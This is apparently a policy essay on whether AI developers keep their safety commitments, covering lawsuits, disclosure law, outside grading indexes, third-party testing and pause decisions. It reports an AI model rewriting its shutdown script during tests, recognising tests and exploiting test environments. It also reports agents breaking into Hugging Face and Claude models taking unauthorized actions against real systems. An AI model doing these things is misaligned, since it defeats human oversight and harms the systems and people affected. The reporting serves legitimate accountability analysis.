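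California wants the court to change how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the practices at issue, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). These remedies could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million penalty. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and new safeguards it has produced since the break-in. The argument that it is being singled out may help against the nuisance claim. It does less to answer the deception claim, because OpenAI's assurances could be misleading even if every laboratory has the same problem.

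Earlier in November, four private advocacy organisations used the same competition law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems but keep building stronger ones. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted resources to counter an unfair practice, but the groups would still have to show that the companies' conduct caused that spending.

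### When a safety promise misleads investors

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a company files before it sells shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). According to the advocacy groups' complaint, Anthropic added in an amended version in November that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

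Two parts of securities law could apply to a filing like this. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy shares sold under a registration statement can sue if the statement contained a materially false claim or left out a fact it needed to include, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, covers statements made anywhere, including on a company's website. But investors who use it must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss.

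Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves, because investors who were warned of a danger can't easily sue over it later. A warning protects them less if the problem has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, which had warned about possible privacy problems without disclosing one it had already found. An AI company would take a similar risk if it described unauthorised actions by its agents as only a possibility when it already knew of several cases.

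The same warnings can hurt a company in other courts. The advocacy groups quote Anthropic's remark about insurance as evidence that the company understands the danger. If a company reassures its customers but warns its investors, opposing lawyers can compare the two statements.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the S-1 played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Even if he is right, investors could not win a lawsuit over a general impression of understatement. They would need a specific fact that Anthropic got wrong or should have included, such as a test it said it always ran but did not. Their losses would also have to come from the share price. Securities law therefore does little about a broken safety promise that doesn't affect the share price, even if it endangers many people.

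### A company that skips a test

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue promises in its framework that outside biologists will test whether each frontier model helps novices make a weapon. In February 2027 the biologists are running late, so the company releases its new model without their test. Nobody is hurt, but an employee reports the missed test to the attorney general.

| Law | What the plaintiff would have to prove | What could follow | If the company had removed the promise first |
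|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, duty to comply | The framework required the test and the company did not run it | Up to $1 million per violation | No breach, if the company published the change and its reasons in time |
| SB 53, false statements | The company made a materially misleading claim about its compliance | Up to $1 million per violation | A breach only if it still claimed to run the test |
| RAISE Act | The company did not adhere to its framework | A penalty, and possibly closer scrutiny | Probably no breach |
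| FTC Act | The promise was likely to mislead customers and mattered to them | Usually an order about future conduct | A weak case, unless customers still had reason to believe the old promise |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The public was likely to be deceived, or the practice was unlawful or unfair | An injunction; the state can also seek civil penalties | A weak deception claim, though the state could still call the release unfair |
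| Securities law | The company misled investors about a material fact; in a fraud case, also knowledge or recklessness, reliance and loss | Damages | A weak case, unless investors had been told of the test and not of its removal |

The duty to comply is the easiest of these to enforce. The state only has to compare the framework with what the company did, whereas a deception case requires an argument about what customers understood, and a securities case needs investors who lost money. The duty to comply is also the easiest to avoid by changing the text. If the company deletes the promise on 1 February, publishes the new framework that day with its reasons, and releases the model on 5 February, it has probably complied with SB 53, because the act requires a justification but does not say it has to be a good one.

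SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change to its framework. Suppose that on 1 February a company approves a change that drops a promised test. It releases the model without running the test on 5 February and updates its website on 28 February. The company could argue that it followed the framework in force and met the deadline. The attorney general could reply that the act requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and that the published version still promised the test on the day of release. The statute doesn't clearly settle which argument is right. Until the update, anyone who read the website would have believed a promise the company had already dropped, which would help the FTC or the state show deception.

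If the company revises its rules honestly, journalists, customers and rivals learn that it dropped a biological weapons test four days before a release. That bad publicity may be the strongest protection SB 53 offers against a company that is willing to change its rules.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

None of these laws lets an American official stop a model for being too dangerous, unless a court accepts the danger as grounds for a broader claim such as nuisance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed changing that in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and give the government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next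 one, though he opposes a general pause.

The power to block training resembles the one Zhou Hui wants China's State Council to have. It would apply at an earlier stage than SB 53, which mostly requires a company to describe and follow its own process. The waiting period would also be a rule that a company could not revise.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry shaping regulation to serve its own interests. Rules modelled on Anthropic's current practice would cost it less than they would cost its rivals, because it already gives outside evaluators access and can afford resident evaluators and large compliance teams more easily than a new competitor can.

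Another possible reason for Anthropic's support is that slowing down alone would lose it customers. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as confirming that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. A law would solve that problem by slowing every leading developer at once. The waiting period would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and could give others time to catch up.

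Both explanations predict that Anthropic would back the law, so its support doesn't show which is right. The details of a bill would be better evidence. A revenue threshold like SB 53's would spare small companies most of the cost, while a requirement that only a few established laboratories could meet would support Sacks's charge. The law's effect would also depend on who chose the evaluators and the tests. If the government did, the company in the example could still delete the mention of biologists from its framework, but it would have to let biologists chosen by the government test the model.

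## Who checks compliance and what the checks found

Most of what the public knows about whether AI companies keep their safety promises comes from outsiders such as market researchers, academics, advocacy groups and specialist testers. Unlike the FTC and California's attorney general, they cannot demand a company's internal records. Some count the safety results that companies publish, while others grade companies on all the evidence they can gather or test the models directly.

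| Check | What the checkers use | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Published test results | How often a company tells the public about its tests | Whether it also tested in private |
| Expert grading | Documents, benchmark scores, news reports and company surveys | How companies' known practices compare | Whether the companies' own accounts are true |
| Outside testing | The model | What the model can do and how well its safeguards hold | Whether the company followed its own rules |

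### Counting published results

SemiAnalysis made the largest count of this kind, which Reuters reported in October 2026. It covers 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The researchers looked for published test results on harmful answers, ways around a model's safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. Each result had to concern a specific model version, so a company's general statement that it takes testing seriously did not count.

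SemiAnalysis could match a safety result to 31 releases and found no safety disclosure at all for 813, or 94.9%. The remaining 13 presumably had some safety material that did not qualify as a result. Nine of the matched results were available by launch. Another 16 came out later, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349, according to SecurityLab (2026), a Russian security news site.

The delays matter most for open weights, because thousands of people may have downloaded a model before a bad result appears.

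SecurityLab reports that only four of the nine results available at launch described how safely the model behaved, and only three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats. The result for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a full assessment of dangerous abilities.

The 813 include models that a company tested thoroughly without publishing anything, as China Economic Review also points out. The total probably includes many minor models too. It averages about 95 releases per developer, or more than one a month since 2021, which suggests that SemiAnalysis counted small, specialised and slightly altered versions. A developer that released a model in six sizes and tested only the largest would get credit for one release in six, even though it had tested the version most likely to be dangerous.

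A missing result also does not always mean a company broke a promise. At least seven of the nine developers signed the AIIA pledge, but only in December 2024, nearly four years into the period.

Small and old models account for only some of the missing results. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, are mostly recent and include the companies' most capable systems. SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93% of them, hardly better than the overall figure.

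The count can't show whether Chinese companies publish less than American ones, because nobody appears to have counted American releases in the same way. Google and Meta have also released many small models, and a full count might reflect poorly on them too. The nearest equivalent is the AI Agent Index, which examined 30 leading agents built mainly in the United States and China. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the agents had a system card of their own, published by their developers. That is 13%, but the index covers only selected leading products, and some of the other developers may have published a card for the model that runs their agent.

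DeepSeek's record shows how hard it is to tell what a company has tested when it doesn't publish the results. When the company released version 3.2 of its model in late 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* objected that it did not appear to have run any safety tests beforehand. Yet the South China Morning Post had reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek completed an evaluation of frontier risks that year. Both could be right, since the evaluation may have covered an earlier model. DeepSeek could have settled the matter by publishing a one-page summary of the evaluation. Without one, a hospital or bank deciding whether to run the model could not rely on the evaluation.

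Several people told Graylin and colleagues that American limits on China's access to computing power can undermine safety there. A shortage of chips might explain why a company skipped a test, but it would not explain why a company did not disclose a test it had run.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Graders avoid the problem of minor models by focusing on each company's best models. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for employees who report wrongdoing. It also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

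Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Each could choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
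|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
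| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 points for that grade.

The five American companies averaged 1.78 points and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Most of the gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI did worse than Z.ai and Alibaba. The French company Mistral came last, despite the European Union's comparatively strict AI rules.

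The size of the gap also depends on what the experts were grading. When the letter grades are converted back to points, the American companies average about 1.8 for risk assessment and the Chinese companies average zero. For current harms, the averages are about 1.5 and 1.4. The risk assessment grade depends on evidence that a company tested for dangerous abilities, while the current harms grade relies largely on benchmark scores, which don't require the company to publish anything. Much of the difference between the countries is therefore in what companies document.

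The near tie on current harms calls for some caution. That area also covers safety incidents and military work, and American companies lost marks over lawsuits about self-harm, sexualised images of minors and harm to children. American courts and newspapers bring many such cases to light, so graders may hear less about harm from Chinese products than from American ones.

The experts found gaps at nearly every company. None had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people do harm. This is a problem for the American frameworks, because their biological thresholds depend on how much a model helps. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. The companies had also done little testing of the risks that arise when staff use a model before its public release. OpenAI, the only company to disclose when outside testing took place, said the testers had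 finished only after a period of broad internal use.

The institute concedes that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. These views may lower every company's grade, but they don't obviously favour either country.

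DeepSeek fell from a D to an F between the winter and summer editions. It published its new policy six months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the next edition may show how much a published framework can raise a grade when the company has little record of following it.

### Other scorecards

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

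A zero on that commitment means that outsiders had no evidence the company had kept its promise. The company may still have protected its weights, since the researchers could score only public information and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. None of the 16 companies is Chinese, so the study allows no comparison between the countries.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and how people use them. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to about 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14.

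DeepSeek does much better on this index than on the Future of Life Institute's, probably because it publishes its weights and detailed technical papers. Engineers can learn a lot from these about how a model works, but not who at DeepSeek could stop a release.

Stelling and colleagues graded 12 frameworks and gave them scores of only 8% to 35%. They judged the quality of the written promises, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still score badly.

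### Whether the graders undervalue Chinese rules

An American-style rubric might miss substantial steps a Chinese company has taken, such as filing its chatbot with the regulator, passing a content assessment and joining the AIIA pledge. Carr (2026) argues more broadly, in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, that Amodei's plan treats China as the difficult last participant in a system that democracies must first build, when China already has extensive rules for assessing, filing and overseeing AI. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) even calls the existing system a gate on releases.

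The Future of Life Institute's choice of indicators partly supports the complaint. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary cooperation: reporting to the G7, signing the EU's code of practice, keeping the Seoul commitments, answering the institute's own survey and endorsing the 2025 statement on superintelligence. China is not in the G7, and none of the ten covers the AIIA pledge or the practices its signatories disclosed in 2025.

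The institute tried to correct for this. It gave graders a summary of China's binding laws, local regulations, standards and policy guidance in each area, so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by American and European assumptions. The grading sheets also covered the state laws of California, New York and Illinois. The graders gave Chinese companies a little credit for the rules they have to follow. The institute wrote that Z.ai's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership", and it wrote the same about Alibaba and DeepSeek. One grader called the commitments signed by companies without a framework "generic and used only as a reference".

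I think the graders are mostly right about the gravest risks. The filing rules deal mainly with illegal content, so full credit for filing would barely raise a company's grade in risk assessment or existential safety. The case for counting filing is stronger under current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba already score higher than Meta and xAI.

The index is a less reliable measure of whether Chinese companies obey Chinese law. The assessments that companies submit to the regulator are generally not public, so the graders could not score them, and a company that complied fully with the filing rules could still get an F.

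### Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 26 November 2026, Concordia AI, an outside tester, published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, the August version of DeepSeek's leading model. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance, so payment did not depend on the results. Concordia AI alone chose the methods and drew the conclusions, and it did not need DeepSeek's approval to publish them.

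The testers had "black-box" access, which means they sent the model prompts and studied its answers without seeing how it worked inside. They compared it with its April predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They looked at five areas:

- Cyberattacks: the model can help people find and exploit security flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
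- Biology: it beats human baselines on some tests and may make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences.
- Chemistry: it knows a lot, but less about hazardous compounds than the strongest model tested.
- Manipulation: its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoids persuading people on harmful topics much more often than before, but still less often than the other models.
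- Loss of control: it has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

Concordia AI also tried to break through the model's safeguards. When testers adapted their attacks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. External guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but this benefits only people who use it through a service that runs the guardrails.

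In tests of whether the model would resist being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

However, the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, particularly in well-known tests of shutdown resistance and of misbehaviour by agents. Concordia AI advises caution about those results. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may treat the shutdown as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve. The 40% figure therefore shows that V4 Pro sometimes interferes with its own shutdown, but it's a poor estimate of how often the model would do so in a real company.

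The testers also saw the model search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. They checked their logs for such cheating and found few exact shortcuts. Cheating can still make a model look more capable than it is, which is another reason to treat small differences between models with care.

DeepSeek chose and paid its tester, Concordia AI, which also offers consulting on AI safety and helped write the risk framework that DeepSeek's policy cites. Concordia therefore has some reason to keep its clients happy. But it published several unflattering findings about DeepSeek, and anyone can try to repeat its tests using the published weights.

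If "0813" means 13 August, the report came out 15 weeks after the model, much longer than the median delay that SemiAnalysis found for late results.

### Who gets access and who controls publication

American companies have recently offered outsiders closer access. In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access and the right to publish what they find. Parekh (2026), in *The Week AI Asked Itself to Slow Down, and Nobody Did*, notes that Anthropic committed to this step alone, while the rest of Amodei's plan depended on governments. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR had such access. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

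In China, CAICT runs tests through the AIIA. Companies register to take part and can receive a certificate, which may help them win customers. In July 2025 CAICT released risk ratings for 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, so the other two presumably did worse. But most of CAICT's published test results are anonymous.

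| Arrangement | Access | Who controls publication | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and DeepSeek | Prompts and answers, with and without guardrails | Concordia AI; DeepSeek did not review the findings | Results for one named version |
| METR at Anthropic | Like an employee's, for six people | METR; Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions | Potentially how the company works, as well as what its models do |
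| OpenAI's four assessors | Within a scope agreed with each | The assessors; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Findings within that scope |
| CAICT and Chinese developers | Tests of the models that companies enter | CAICT | Mostly anonymous results |

Concordia AI had the fewest restrictions on what it could publish but the narrowest view of the company. METR has broader access but less freedom to publish. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners represent a regulator, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Even a narrow redaction could remove the one figure that would show a broken promise, so it matters whether METR can at least say what kind of information is missing.

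OpenAI's terms for outside testers seem to have improved. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an earlier arrangement in which testers could publish freely about a model once it was public, but needed OpenAI's approval to publish work done before the release. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system cards. The newer assessors publish independently, though if publication is long delayed, customers might still not see a warning until after a release.

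METR's presence at both companies could help it recognise when one is doing much less than is feasible. But a small field of testers would then be judging most of the world's leading models. Checks by others may be hard to arrange. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

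CAICT's checks reach more Chinese companies than any other body's. Because the results are anonymous, some companies may submit models they would otherwise withhold. Developers can fix the faults CAICT finds, and officials may learn from the pattern of results. But anonymous results don't help customers choose between models or let outsiders check whether a particular company has kept its pledge.

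Chinese tests also need to continue long enough to show change. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* checked whether the makers of three Chinese safety benchmarks had kept them going, including CAICT's and one that the testing group SuperCLUE launched in September 2023. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities had begun building a new state-led benchmark by July 2026. The new benchmark's concerns include data leaks and made-up answers, which matter to ordinary users but are very different from the dangers in DeepSeek's policy.

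### Auditing the promise itself

Suppose a company promises to test every new model for hacking ability before its own staff start using it. An outside laboratory later finds the public version harmless. The company may still have broken its promise by running the test three weeks after staff got the model. It would have kept this promise if it had tested on time, found a serious danger and recorded it.

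To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs the date staff got access, the date and results of the test, and the version of the policy then in force. Interviewing the people who ran the test and finding out who approved any exception would also help. Testers cannot learn any of this from a model's answers. For example, even a perfect test of V4 Pro would not show whether DeepSeek's ethics committee had met.

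METR's access at Anthropic could make this kind of audit possible if the six people can see internal records and choose their own questions. The Future of Life Institute's graders credited Anthropic's framework for providing for outside checks on whether staff follow its procedures, but one faulted the company for having "no independent audit". OpenAI's assessors could do similar work only if their agreed scope includes the company's decisions as well as its models.

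DeepSeek has not announced an audit of its new policy. Readers of its model cards can see if the required statement is missing, but an auditor could also check whether DeepSeek chose sensible rival models for comparison, whether it turned the filters off, and whether the committee saw the bad results as well as the good.

Where no auditor has access, the public may depend on employees to report problems. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026, and both scored at or near zero on quality control for their reporting systems. The institute recommended that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek adopt and publish whistleblowing policies. Some graders noted that DeepSeek and Z.ai had no reported cases of retaliation, which could mean that the companies treat critics well or that nobody has felt able to complain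 in public.

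## What companies did when a commitment became costly

An auditor can compare a company's conduct only with the promise in force at the time, and the company can usually change the promise. A promise is easy to keep while a company's models are far from dangerous. It becomes harder to keep when a model nears a threshold and the promise requires a delay, because customers and researchers may go to a competitor in the meantime. Anthropic, OpenAI and MiniMax all had to choose between speed and caution in 2026.

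### Ways out of a promise

A company can leave a commitment without openly breaking it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains most of the usual exits.

| Way out | Anthropic's wording | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | The board approves changes "in consultation with the LTBT", the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Replacing any promise, and publishing the new text as late as the day it takes effect |
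| Competition | A delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | Resuming when a competitor catches up |
| Undefined terms | Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" "in its plain meaning" | Disputing whether a danger is grave enough to count |
| Discretion over residual risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination" | Going ahead when those two judge the risk acceptable |
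| Deviation | Anthropic will keep to the safeguards it describes or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations" | Departing from a safeguard and explaining it later |

Revising the policy gives a company the most freedom to drop a commitment, because a revision can remove any clause. Anthropic put four versions of its policy into effect in the 20 months to May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revisions need not weaken a policy, and one of these gave the Trust its power to request outside review. But a customer who relied on the February version would have had to check four later versions by 8 July.

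An appendix on competitors, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes, matters more to whether Anthropic would pause. In version 3.0 it covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily a delay.

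The appendix does not require a delay when a competitor is close behind and careless. The pressure to hurry would be greatest in that case, which may also be the most likely one. In November 2026 Amodei described leading American companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a competitor clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the danger, and announce it. These steps make an adjustment slower and more visible, but OpenAI makes all the judgements itself. DeepSeek's levels change with other companies' releases, which can have much the same effect without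 a formal exception.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy from 2023 required the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Pausing was still the default in the October 2024 version, but a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that default. It turned its stricter standards into recommendations for the whole industry and replaced the pause with the safety roadmap, the risk reports and the conditional delays in the appendix. It also promised to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it had followed its main procedures. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass even if its model were dangerous.

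Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had expected thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

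The federal government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for higher levels also looked unachievable for a single company. RAND had described its highest security standard as "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

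Anthropic argued mainly that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This serious argument would apply to any company that promised to stop alone. But Anthropic conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before then, in the same month that it reported growing difficulty in ruling out that its best model had crossed the threshold for automated research.

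The strongest point against Anthropic is the timing of its withdrawal, because a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. In its favour, Anthropic withdrew the promise openly and published its reasons. If the thresholds were as ambiguous as Anthropic said, it could have kept the promise and concluded that each new model fell just short of them, which would have looked better but told the public less.

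### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety promises worthless. The Wall Street Journal attributed the policy change to competitive pressure, which Mowshowitz calls an oversimplification that "doesn't seem wrong". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports that Chris Painter, METR's policy director, took the change as a sign that Anthropic believed it had to enter "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models.

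In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute first recommended that Anthropic reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, so rewriting it did not breach its text. The objection is stronger for people who acted on the old promise. Amodei has written that many of the company's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and some of them may have counted the promise to pause among those practices.

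Law is a weak explanation for the revision. California's duty to comply had taken effect eight weeks earlier, which gave every large developer a reason to promise less, but Anthropic says it meets such laws through separate compliance documents. Government pressure is also a weak explanation, although the timing is suggestive. At about the same time, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei to roll back the company's safeguards or risk losing a $200 million contract. That dispute was over using Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which the scaling policy does not cover. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use and lost the contract.

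In the same period, Anthropic kept one restriction knowing what it would lose, and dropped another that could have made it fall behind the leading developers. Competition best explains the difference, and Anthropic gave a similar reason.

Some of the goals that replaced the pause have produced results. Anthropic recorded in October that it had finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, ahead of a January 2027 target, and it added goals for the physical security of its data centres. The company did not have to stop if it missed these goals, but they may have helped it finish work sooner, which Anthropic had said was their purpose.

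### The November statement and Anthropic's answer

The dispute resumed on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Signatories to a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision on pauses, The Next Web reported. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

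The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Some were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They agreed that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings, but did not necessarily agree on which should change. Because Tegmark signed, the statement and the institute's grades are not fully independent criticisms.

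Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published 12 days later, answers the charge of racing. He writes that Anthropic's "race to the top" means showing that careful practices are possible and letting competition for staff and customers spread them, not building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field and that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

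Amodei also writes that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise to pause depends on the company's own belief. Outsiders could argue about whether a model had crossed a threshold in the old policy, but they cannot observe whether Anthropic's leaders have lost confidence.

### OpenAI pauses some of its training

In July 2026, OpenAI stopped internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways OpenAI's tests had missed. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), the company built new tests, monitored the model's work as a whole, and then restored limited access. Few people were using the model, so the pause probably required little sacrifice.

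The August pause was more disruptive. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

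Liu describes an OpenAI post of 18 November in similar terms, saying it covers risk management from training to release and mentions a pause in internal training. The post may be a later description of the same events, or Liu may have the month wrong.

The Preparedness Framework explains only part of what OpenAI did. It called for a halt at the Critical threshold, but it had no threshold for a break-in during a test, and OpenAI's two-week halt covered more than Astra. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), but the sequence of events suggests that the break-in mattered a lot.

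Legal risk may have added to the pressure, since California's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI's security that month. No law required OpenAI to stop training, but a company under such an investigation has good reason to fix its security before continuing.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that laboratories should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, voluntarily or because they have to, and that pacing doesn't mean a fixed delay. By that measure, the length of the pause matters less than the standard OpenAI had to meet before resuming. OpenAI described its new security controls in some detail, but for the largest run it said only that it wanted "more evidence of alignment". It was also about to rewrite the framework that had called for a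 halt.

### Anthropic slows down without a rule

Anthropic slowed some of its work three times in the second half of 2026, and the new policy did not clearly require any of these slowdowns.

In August, Anthropic said it had no plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be stronger than its best public one. It had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis of a risky internal model but does not forbid releasing the model. Holding Model 2 back protected the public from its misuse but didn't stop Anthropic's staff from using it, and the company was not slowing development broadly.

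Anthropic later paused some training after Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards in tests, took unauthorised actions against real systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company stopped developing new product features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. The old scaling policy was meant to work in a similar way, with an incident leading to a stop and a condition for restarting, but Anthropic wrote these criteria after the incident.

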